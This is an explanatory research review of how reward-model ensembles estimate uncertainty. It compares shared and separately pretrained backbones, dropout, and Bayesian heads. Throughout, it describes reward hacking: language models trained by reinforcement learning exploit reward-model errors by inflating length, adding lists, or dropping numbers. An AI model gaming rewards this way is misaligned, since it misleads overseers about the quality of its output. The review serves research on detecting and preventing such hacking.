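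The networks' mistakes are more direct evidence of agreement than the distances between their weights, which reveal little about predictions. There were fewer images that only one of two networks misclassified when both were fine-tuned copies than when one or both were trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues also looked at the images that a fine-tuned network misclassified and a network trained from scratch got right. Most were ambiguous, and another fine-tuned copy made very similar mistakes. An ensemble of fine-tuned copies would not reveal these errors, but a network with a different training history could.

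An earlier paper, *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019), explains why ensembles had a good reputation. It compared image classifiers trained from scratch, each from different random weights, with variants sampled around a single trained network, for instance by dropout. The separately trained networks had nearly unrelated weights and disagreed on many images. The variants predicted much like the original network, even when their weights were far from its weights. At equal accuracy, separate training gave more varied predictions, and its advantage grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks.

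*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev et al., 2023) later compared ensembles of five image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained network with ensembles fine-tuned from five separately pretrained networks. Separate pretraining raised accuracy by 0.17 to 2.42 percentage points, depending on the task and the kind of pretraining. The classifiers fine-tuned from the same network again had no significant barrier between them.

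Sadrtdinov and colleagues then tried to close the accuracy gap without more pretraining. Higher learning rates and longer training pushed networks out of the shared region, but each network lost the benefit of pretraining and the ensemble became less accurate. Gleave and Irving had expected such a tradeoff. Exploring more of the region without leaving it worked better. In scene recognition, accuracy was 62.2% with ordinary fine-tuning from one network, 64.2% with a method that spread the members out after an initial round of fine-tuning, and 64.7% with separate pretraining. Some of the similarity thus came from the fine-tuning procedure rather than the starting network. The study measured the ensembles' accuracy but not how well disagreement predicted errors.

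*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight current pretrained language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, to the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. This training had changed almost every part of the network, but only slightly. The average change ranged from 0.6% of the size of the original weights in a Mistral model to 15.6% in the smallest Llama model. In Qwen2.5-7B it was 1.5%, so two versions fine-tuned from it that each changed by that much would differ by at most 3%.

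Wang also measured the loss at weights between the original and trained versions of each model. Four models had no barrier. The smallest Llama model had a barrier of about 2.7 nats, and models that had gone through much more pretraining on code or mathematics had barriers of 6.7 to 7.8 nats. The amount of further training therefore matters, and fine-tuning on a modest set of comparisons should produce little or no barrier. This evidence is indirect because Wang compared each model with its own starting point, not with a second fine-tuned copy, and none of the models was a reward model.

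Model merging, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models into one, relies on the same closeness. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that merging works best for models with a common pretrained ancestor, because their weights are closer together and the loss barriers between them are lower than for independently trained models.

Models in the same low-loss region may still make different errors. The loss between two models' weights is low on the data that researchers test, but the models could differ on unfamiliar text. Small changes in weights can also have large effects, such as turning a raw language model into a chatbot. The evidence from weights makes shared errors likely in reward models, but researchers must compare the models' predictions to establish how common those errors are.

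### Networks that agree without a common starting point

Networks trained separately from random weights often agree even where they are wrong, so a shared pretrained network is not the whole explanation.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items, such as points on a road network, by repeatedly combining information from neighbors. Each member started from its own random weights. In image classification, an ensemble typically assigns about 20% more probability to the correct labels than a single network does. On the graph classification tasks, the gain was under 1%. On the regression tasks, it was usually around 5% and at most about 14%, and it came mostly from better average predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.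 Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results as ensembles of five.

In predicting traffic speeds, the ensemble was so overconfident that its loss was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 from giving every road the same average speed and spread. A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, had a loss of 0.98. More uncertainty would have lowered the ensemble's loss, but its members disagreed too little to provide it.

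The ensemble members had dissimilar weights but computed nearly the same function. Averaging their weights generally produced a worse network, which would be surprising if the weights had all been in one low-loss region.

Vieira and colleagues trace this to the way graph networks smooth predictions between neighbors. Every member fits the labeled points, so the members agree there. If each member's predictions also change slowly between neighbors, the differences between members change slowly too, and stay small near labeled points. They proved a limit on total disagreement that depends on how smooth the predictions are and how well the unlabeled points connect to the labeled ones. The proof does not carry over to reward models, which have no such graph, but it shows that the architecture and training data can produce a large shared error without pretraining.

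Size may have a similar effect. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers from scratch, divided them into groups, and measured the disagreement between the groups' average predictions. Larger groups disagreed less. This follows from the formula above. If each member is an average of M networks, its individual variance shrinks from 1 − ρ to (1 − ρ)/M, and the shared part stays the same. With a correlation of 0.9 and groups of ten, disagreement drops from 0.1 to 0.01.

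Kirsch hypothesizes that one wide network behaves like such a group because its layers average over many units. In ensembles of ten networks trained to read handwritten digits, making the networks wider left accuracy about the same but lowered mutual information, including on pictures of clothing and house numbers. Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network, and their mutual information came close to that of an ensemble of separately trained networks. Kirsch notes that this is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it.

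Disagreement fell in these digit experiments, but it did not rank inputs any worse. In wider networks it was slightly better at separating pictures of clothing from digits, so the harm was mostly to its scale. With the grouped classifiers, the ranking got worse too, and disagreement became somewhat less able to distinguish house numbers from the kinds of photographs in the training data. Low disagreement in a large reward model is therefore not enough to show that disagreement would select comparisons badly.

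### What a shared backbone gives up

Even if separately trained networks share some errors, putting every member on one backbone adds more. Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, divide an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty accordingly. Imagine an ensemble that varies both the backbone and the small components that distinguish members on the same backbone. Its mutual information is the sum of two terms:

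total = disagreement between backbones + average disagreement within a backbone.

An ensemble with one backbone can measure only the disagreement among heads on that backbone. Suppose two plausible backbones have two heads each. The heads on one backbone give probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95 that response A is preferred, and the heads on the other give 0.05 and 0.15. The mutual information is 0.383 nats across all four heads but only 0.014 nats within each backbone's pair. A team using either backbone alone would measure less than 4% of the uncertainty and conclude that the comparison needed no label.

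Şuteu and Şerban built ensembles whose members each have their own head and their own scaling factors, which make some features count more and others less, but share the rest of the backbone. They expected these ensembles to cope well with blurred or noisy images, because the backbone still represents their content, but to have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of images, because members can only reweight existing features, which may not capture what matters in those images.

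Their results with pretrained image models mostly fit this explanation. Calibration stayed nearly constant as they corrupted the images more severely. On ImageNet, the ensemble was worse than a single network at detecting unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, scoring 78.0 against 79.0 on a scale where 50 is chance. It was slightly better on images that looked very different, scoring 89.2 against 88.1. When members shared a backbone but trained it from scratch, detection improved with larger networks and harder tasks, which suggests that a pretrained backbone limits the ensemble more than one the members train together.

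Text was an exception. In classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, the shared-backbone ensemble scored 75.4 at detecting unfamiliar text, compared with 70.2 for a single model and 74.8 for an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models. Reward models also take text as input, so the weakness in image models may not carry over to them, although this result comes from one fairly easy task. Şuteu and Şerban acknowledge that none of the ensembles in their pretrained comparisons used independent backbones, so their experiments cannot show how much disagreement between backbones would have added.

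For reward models, this suggests splitting the shared error into two parts. One comes from the particular backbone and would change if developers pretrained it again from another random seed. The other comes from the architecture and the data, and would remain. Suppose these parts have variances of 0.4 and 0.5, and each member's individual error has a variance of 0.1. In a fine-tune ensemble, whose members share one pretrained backbone, disagreement is 0.1 and the average of five members has a squared error of 0.92. In a pretrain ensemble, whose members have separately pretrained backbones, disagreement rises to 0.5 and the squared error of the average falls to 0.60. Architecture and data account for 0.5 of that remaining error, which does not show up as disagreement in either ensemble.

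## Google's 25 reward models: new pretraining seeds against new fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, built the ensemble that Gleave and Irving lacked, in which each member has a separately pretrained backbone. They wanted to know whether ensembles prevent reward hacking, in which a language model learns to write texts that score well without being better. Their experiments are also the most direct test of the idea that a shared backbone makes reward models agree.

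### Five backbones, each fine-tuned five times

The Google researchers used T5, a language model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five networks from scratch on C4, a large collection of web pages. The five at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. None went through all of C4, so each learned from a different sample of its pages.

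The researchers then fine-tuned each backbone five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. They compared fine-tune ensembles, made of five models that share a backbone, with pretrain ensembles, made of five models with different backbones. Both kinds used the same fine-tuning data, so a difference between them must come from pretraining. The design cannot show whether the initial weights or the sample of text matters more, because the pretraining seed changed both.

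The team trained reward models for three tasks. For summarization, they used the same Reddit comparisons as Gleave and Irving. For helpful dialogue, they trained on half of a set of 44,000 comparisons between chatbot replies. For factual consistency, where the model judges whether a short news summary follows from the article, they trained on labeled examples of whether one text follows from another instead of comparisons.

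The team used the reward models for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning. To evaluate the results, they trained a larger T5 reward model on the same data. Because it might share the smaller models' mistakes, they also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on the preference data, to pick the better of two answers. They prompted it with each pair in both orders and took a majority vote over eight samples per order.

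### Agreement on familiar and unfamiliar text

On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reward models differed more when used to pick the best of many new responses. At the largest size, all models gave a randomly sampled summary an average reward of 0.67. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average of 2.88. Models with the same backbone gave those picks 2.63, and models with other backbones gave them 2.35. If we treat the scores from other backbones as more accurate, the selecting model overrated its picks by 0.53 points, and models with the same backbone repeated just over half of that error. At the two smaller sizes, they repeated more than 70%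 of the error. The true overestimate may be larger, since models with different backbones can also share errors.

The same pattern appears in how often two models choose the same response out of 16. Chance agreement would be about 6%.

| Task and model size | Same backbone | Different backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% |
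| Dialogue, 220 million | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two models with different backbones chose different responses more than half the time on both tasks and at every size. Models with the same backbone also disagreed often, 43% to 45% of the time at the largest size. The gap between the two disagreement rates narrows as the models grow, from 25 percentage points to 17 on summaries and from 21 to 11 on dialogue, mostly because models with the same backbone disagree more often. Three sizes are too few to say whether this continues in much larger models.

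Disagreement over which of two responses is better is more relevant to labeling than disagreement over larger sets. At the largest model size, models with the same backbone ranked 14% of summary pairs differently, and models with different backbones 22%. If the members' reward differences are normally distributed, the disagreement rates imply that the pretrain ensemble has a little over twice as much variance between members as the fine-tune ensemble at the largest size, and nearly four times as much at the smallest. This fits the conjecture that a shared backbone hides some of the uncertainty, but the figures do not show whether the extra disagreement falls on the pairs that the ensemble gets wrong.

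Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the team sampled five summaries per post from the model in training and measured how similarly the reward models ranked them. Agreement fell further as training went on, especially when the model could move far from its starting point. Reward models with different backbones agreed less than those that shared one.

Later work also suggests that pretraining contributes to differences between reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. They used the models to score every word or word piece in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and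 freedom, and Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. With 77,000 comparisons, this gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

Eisenstein and colleagues had only about 22,000 comparisons for each dialogue model, so much of each backbone's influence plausibly survived fine-tuning. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Christian and colleagues trained only small adapters, and Llama and Gemma differ in much more than a random seed. Another sign of the backbone's influence comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, in which reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did.

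### Better answers from separately pretrained members

In the best-of-n tests, n was 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue. The win rate is the percentage of prompts for which the judge scored the selected response above an unselected response from the same language model. These results are for the larger T5 judge and ensembles that average their members' rewards.

| Task and model size | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
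|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretrain ensemble outperformed the fine-tune ensemble and the single model in every row of the table. The fine-tune ensemble achieved about 40% of the pretrain ensemble's gain over a single model on summaries and 50% to 70% on dialogue. A larger reward model usually helped more than either ensemble. On both tasks, a single 770-million-parameter model beat a pretrain ensemble of the smallest models, even though the ensemble had more parameters in total.

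PaLM 2 gave the same order for summaries at the largest size, with the pretrain ensemble at 82.3%, the fine-tune ensemble at 79.7% and single models at 77.5%. All these differences were statistically significant. On dialogue, the fine-tune ensemble (81.8%) and the pretrain ensemble (81.3%) did not differ significantly, but both were significantly better than single models (77.5%). The advantage of separate pretraining in best-of-n is therefore well supported for summaries but not for dialogue.

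Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a reward model, because training can change what the language model writes to exploit the reward model's errors. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the reward as the language model moves away from the original, measured by KL divergence. The team trained a separate language model to convergence for each of several penalty weights. When they lowered the weight from 0.05 to 0.025 with the smallest reward models on dialogue, the judge's average score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for single reward models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for fine-tune ensembles and from 1.75 to 1.22 for pretrain ensembles. The looser penalty had let the language model find responses that the reward models overrated. Pretrain ensembles showed this drop in the judge's score only at the smallest size, while fine-tune ensembles showed it more often and single models most often.

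For factual consistency, both ensembles were only slightly better than single models and differed very little from each other. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a reward for a single quality has simple solutions that every ensemble member overrates. A very short summary, for example, contains few claims that could be false.

### How much of the gain came from disagreement

Averaging can improve results even if the members' disagreement is useless. The study partly checked this by trying the median, the minimum, and the average minus the standard deviation, in addition to the average reward. Subtracting the standard deviation penalizes responses on which the members disagree.

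The differences were small, and the plain average was usually best or close to it. For summaries at the largest size, the pretrain ensemble won 90.0% of the time with the average and 89.5% with the penalty. On dialogue, the penalty lowered the win rate from 81.6% to 79.7%. With the smallest models on summaries, it raised the rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. In reinforcement learning, the penalty sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

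Most of the benefit in best-of-n thus came from averaging. The win rates are therefore limited evidence about active learning, since a rule that selects comparisons by disagreement does not use the more accurate average. The check is also limited because the team subtracted one standard deviation and reported no other weights, and too strong a penalty can reject good responses along with bad ones.

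Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found much the same with five reward models from several model families. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 math problems, and the ensemble picked one answer per problem. Picking by average score gave correct answers to 12 problems, and a rule that penalized disagreement gave correct answers to 13, which is no meaningful difference. The ensemble chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did. Because the language model rarely produced a correct answer, this test could show little difference between the rules.

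### Mistakes that more varied members still shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also read what the language models wrote after reinforcement learning with a pretrain ensemble, and counted some features that had become common.

In dialogue, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50% when the team trained with the ensemble, and also when it trained separately with three of the ensemble's five members. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of preferred replies and the same share of rejected ones.

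Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and contained more text copied from the posts. The longest passage shared with the post grew from 28 characters to 49 on average. Labelers did prefer slightly longer summaries, but the new ones were far longer than is typical of the preference data. With the factual-consistency reward, summaries instead became much shorter and mostly stopped including numbers. Saying that a company cut jobs is less likely to be wrong than saying it cut 1,200, but it is also less useful.

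The changes in length occurred with every member of the ensemble and with the ensemble itself. The lists are more ambiguous, because two of the five members did not produce them at the same rate. Those two may have scored lists lower than the others did, in which case the disagreement was a warning sign that was lost in the average. The team's counts were for an ensemble that used the average, so they do not show whether penalizing disagreement would have reduced the number of lists.

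The explanation in "Helping or Herding?" is that reinforcement learning moves the text far from the training data, where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way. The paper cites earlier work on artificial data, in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but were overconfident far from the data. Reinforcement learning pushes text away from such a boundary, toward responses that every member scores highly.

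Agreement can fall during training while the members continue to share a mistake, such as rewarding length. Suppose labelers slightly favor longer summaries, and three members learn to add 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 points of reward per extra character. For a summary ten characters longer than usual, the bonus averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. For one that is 120 characters longer, both figures are twelve times as large, at 1.2 and about 0.2. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average still leaves a bonus of about one point for the extra length.

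A bias in the comparisons can give every member such a bonus, whatever its backbone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets. Very few comparisons may be enough to teach such a bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added false labels to a clean dataset, so that 1.4% of the comparisons favored a response only because it was formatted as a list. An ordinary reward model trained on this dataset preferred the list version 92.5% of the time. Five new backbones would probably all learn the same preference from such data.

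The lists in the dialogue experiment are harder to explain this way, because labelers did not prefer them overall. Labelers may have favored lists for certain kinds of questions, or the reward models may have responded to something that usually comes with a list, such as a large number of suggestions. The study did not establish which.

### Sharing errors across model families

If new seeds are not enough, a natural next step is to combine models that different developers pretrained on different data. Several 2026 studies did this with language models as judges, and their results suggest that it helps but that the models still share many errors.

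*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shops, used 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt. The correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges provided about as much independent evidence as 2.6 judges with unrelated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a panel of ten judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. In that study, two judges that differed only in the seed of their final training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Afrin and Shihab estimated that one of their panels of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

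Measuring the errors in these studies required an outside source of correct answers. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the ensemble members share.

Using several model families did not prevent reward hacking either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on math problems with a reward averaged over four judges built from Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model in training, which may have made the reward easier to exploit.

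### A more favorable result with one backbone

Shortly before Eisenstein and colleagues published, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported much better results with fine-tune ensembles. Its five reward models started from the same small model in the open Pythia family and had the same training data. They differed only in the initial weights of their heads and the order of the comparisons.

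The synthetic labels for the training comparisons came from a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, which others had trained on human preferences. The same model later judged the results. In some experiments the team flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the gold score over single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped labels. The gold score did not decline as n grew when the team used the minimum reward or subtracted a multiple of the variance, but it did decline with the plain average and noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance-penalty methods needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent a decline, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final score.

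The reinforcement learning results are also some of the better evidence that disagreement within a fine-tune ensemble can be useful. While the language model trained on the plain average, the variance between members rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3, so the model was finding responses that only some members overrated. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and noisy labels, a language model trained with a penalty on this variance won 63% of comparisons against models trained with a single reward model, while one trained on the plain average won 56%, with an uncertainty of about three points on each figure. In best-of-n, the variance penalty and the plain average were nearly equal.

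The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that fine-tune ensembles tend to beat single reward models. Coste and colleagues had no pretrain ensemble, so they could not measure how much a shared backbone reduced the benefit of ensembling. Eisenstein and colleagues compared both kinds of ensemble and found that their fine-tune ensembles had missed a good part of the possible gain.

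The labels probably explain much of the remaining difference. In the synthetic setup, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. If it had learned from people to overrate long answers, a reward model that also overrated them would still count as correct. Flipping labels at random adds noise but favors no style, so it doesn't create a consistent bias that all ensemble members would learn. Human comparisons can contain such biases, and Eisenstein and colleagues looked for their effects by reading the outputs.

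A gold score can miss factual errors, as a sample answer from Coste and colleagues shows. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the language model trained with the ensemble's variance penalty named Seattle-Tacoma International but placed it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is roughly 14 miles south. The model trained with a single reward model said 10 miles, which is closer to the truth, but then repeated itself at length, a problem the ensemble had prevented.

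Training length also differed. Coste and colleagues mostly stopped reinforcement learning after 3,000 steps, although one run with a small KL penalty remained stable for 10,000. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each penalty weight on the two tasks with comparisons. They argue that a model stopped earlier may not yet exploit all the weaknesses of its reward model.

Google's T5 judge had a blind spot similar to the gold model's, because it was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. On dialogue, PaLM 2 detected reward hacking earlier than the T5 judge did, when the language model had moved less far from its starting point. The T5 judge therefore probably made the ensembles look somewhat better than they were.

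### The missing test of disagreement

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that separate pretraining makes ensemble members disagree more and improves their average. They did not measure how well disagreement predicted the ensemble's error on individual comparisons, which Gleave and Irving had tested with their oracle, or use disagreement to choose comparisons for labeling. Separate pretraining may well improve uncertainty estimates too, but a pretrain ensemble could disagree more on every comparison and still be no better at ranking them by likely error.

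The missing test no longer requires pretraining new models. Eisenstein and colleagues released their T5 checkpoints, and *PolyPythias* (2025) later added 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five sizes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used Pythia and two other collections to measure how much models from different seeds differ in predicting text. To repeat the oracle test, a team could fine-tune one reward model from each pretraining seed and an equal number from a single seed, then compare how strongly disagreement correlates with error in each ensemble. The oracle should have a backbone that neither ensemble uses, so that it favors neither.

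## Dropout, adapters and small heads compared

Few teams can pretrain a separate backbone for every ensemble member, and fine-tuning full copies of one backbone also takes a lot of compute. Much of the later work on reward-model uncertainty therefore varies only a small part of the network. Researchers usually chose one such method and applied it directly, which made the methods hard to compare. *RewardUQ*, a paper from ETH Zurich, compares four of them using the same training data and the same scoring.

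### Four cheaper estimators

Each method gives every response a reward r and an uncertainty u.

A head ensemble freezes the backbone and trains many small networks on its embedding. The ETH team used 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, such a head has about 145,000 weights. All the heads use the same embedding, so the backbone processes each text only once. The mean of the heads' outputs is r, and their standard deviation is u.

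To keep the heads different, the team could penalize each one for moving away from its own random starting weights. Their search for good settings also tried training without a penalty, which worked best for two of the ten backbones. The search turned off reward centering for three backbones, so u may include some of the arbitrary offsets that centering removes.

An adapter ensemble uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the adapter has rank 16, the thin matrices contain 32,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. The ETH team trained eight adapters, each with its own linear head. Unlike heads, adapters can change the embedding, but the whole network has to run once for each adapter.

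Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, and developers normally disable it afterwards. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. They argued that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, so running it several times with different units switched off shows how uncertain it is.

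Mehta and colleagues used dropout to select comparisons in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023), partly because large language models leave little memory for other methods. They trained the language model by direct preference optimization, which gives it an implicit reward:

r(x, y) = c · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability, and c is a constant. Mehta and colleagues wanted to measure the uncertainty of the model that would write the responses, not of a separate reward model. In the ETH team's version, dropout acts on the embedding just before the layer that predicts the next token. Twenty random masks, each switching off different units, give 20 rewards, with average r and standard deviation u.

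The Bayesian linear head has a single set of weights w on a frozen embedding, and calculates how precisely the training comparisons determine them. It starts from a prior in which every weight is normally distributed around zero with variance 1/λ. After training, it approximates the range of plausible weights by a normal distribution around the best fit, with covariance H⁻¹, where

H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

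The sum runs over the training comparisons, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. The uncertainty of the reward for an embedding z is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Each comparison adds to H in the direction in which its two embeddings differ, which lowers u for texts that lie in that direction.

The standard approximation would also multiply each comparison's term by P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of the chosen response. The ETH team left this factor out because it changes whenever the weights change, so the whole sum would need recomputing after every new batch of labels. Without it, H depends only on the embeddings, not the raters' answers, and the head measures how well the comparisons cover the embedding space. Because the omitted factor is never more than 0.25, the head's standard deviation is too small by a factor of at least two where data is plentiful.

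### What last-layer dropout measures

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding, Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ. Dropout with rate p sets each zᵢ to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p to keep the average reward unchanged. Each term becomes wᵢzᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The average of sᵢ is 1 and its variance is

(1 − p) · 1/(1 − p)² − 1 = p/(1 − p).

The units switch off independently, so the variances add up:

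Var(r) = p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ wᵢ²zᵢ².

For the difference between two responses under the same mask, replace zᵢ with the difference between their embeddings.

The formula does not include the number of similar training examples, so a large weight produces a large variance however many comparisons it was learned from. With a frozen backbone, new data can change the variance only by changing the weights.

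In a simple example, an embedding has two features: whether a response answers the question and whether it includes a medical warning. The responses differ by one unit in only the first feature in 99 training comparisons, and by one unit in only the second in three others. Training gives the features weights of 2 and 0.5, respectively. With a drop rate of 0.1 and λ = 1, the standard deviation of the reward difference for a new comparison is as follows.

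| | Responses differ in answering the question | Responses differ in the medical warning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training comparisons | 99 | 3 |
| Dropout | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Bayesian head | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Dropout, ten times the data | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Bayesian head, ten times the data | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The last two rows assume that the new data supports the same weights. Dropout gives higher uncertainty to the feature that the training data covers better, so selecting comparisons by dropout uncertainty would send raters the less useful one. If no training comparison had differed in the medical warning, a penalty on large weights would have pulled the warning's weight to zero. The dropout uncertainty would then also be zero, while the Bayesian head would give its maximum uncertainty of 1.

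Applying the Bayesian head to single responses can also mislead. Two responses to the same prompt share features such as the topic, and comparisons provide no information about the weights on features that never differ within a pair. If a third feature marks the topic and equals 1 for both responses, it adds 1/λ to the variance of each reward, however many comparisons a team collects, but it cancels in the difference. For choosing comparisons, z should therefore be the difference between the two embeddings.

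The dropout formula is exact only for a linear reward. The implicit reward in the ETH team's version sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so the formula is only a rough approximation there. The spread still comes from a fixed drop rate applied to one set of fitted weights.

### Osband's objection and the reply

Ian Osband, who worked on uncertainty at DeepMind, criticized dropout soon after it became popular for estimating uncertainty. An appendix to *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), which Osband wrote with several colleagues, compares dropout with a bootstrapped ensemble on a small problem. The dropout samples stayed close to their average because, according to the appendix, dropout "only perturbs locally from a single neural network fit". Fort and colleagues later found the same pattern in image classifiers.

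In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) agreed that a fixed drop rate is a problem, because the network can then reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights. To have no uncertainty, it would need weights of zero, and then it could not fit the data. Gal and colleagues instead learned the rate during training and added a penalty that favors a rate of 0.5. They divided this penalty by the number of training examples, so it weakens as data accumulates and the rate can fall.

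They tested this on points scattered around a straight line. With 10 points, the learned rates were close to 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread of the predictions had narrowed.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, stated the objection as a short proof. Dropout training minimizes the average loss over the data and the random masks. Copying every example ten times doesn't change this average, so the best weights and the dropout predictions stay the same. Dropout at a fixed rate therefore gives the same uncertainty for a dataset as for ten copies of it, whereas under exact Bayesian inference the copies would count as new evidence and reduce the uncertainty. They called the proof somewhat contrived but argued that the flaw can lead to very bad decisions. In a footnote, they acknowledged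 that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation as data grows, but without any guarantee of how quickly it improves or how large the error is.

Learning the dropout rate would not help in the two-feature example. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces one standard deviation from 0.67 to 0.46 and the other from 0.17 to 0.11, but leaves them in the wrong order. Selection uses only the order, and a single rate for the whole layer cannot change that order unless the weights change. The ETH team kept the rate fixed during training, choosing 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for each backbone by its performance on held-out data.

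### The setup and the ranking score

The ETH team used two families of backbones. One was Qwen 3, a series of general language models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other was Skywork-Reward-V2, in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These are Qwen 3 models that Skywork's developers had already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Adapters and dropout take more computation, so the team tested them only on backbones with up to 4 billion parameters.

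The team trained on three datasets: UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons; Skywork's public preference data, with about 77,000; and the data for the Tulu 3 language model, with about 273,000. They chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning.

To rank the methods, the team put an interval around each reward, from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. A good method should be confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong. Let a be the accuracy, C the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and E the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

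S = C / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − E / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

At 80% accuracy, a confident mistake costs about 2.3 times as much as a confident correct prediction earns.

The score depends on both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates. A model with 80% accuracy that is confident in half of its correct predictions but only a quarter of its mistakes scores 0.34. Its uncertainty is informative, yet a model with the same accuracy that is confident in every prediction scores 0.40, and would score 0.62 at 90% accuracy. A better backbone can therefore raise the score considerably even if the uncertainty estimates do not improve.

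The score also depends on the width of the intervals. The team set β to 2 for head ensembles and dropout but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Changing β changes which predictions count as confident, but it does not change which response has the highest u. A method could therefore move up the ranking without getting better at selecting comparisons.

### The backbone matters more than the method

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The backbone and its size made more difference than the method.

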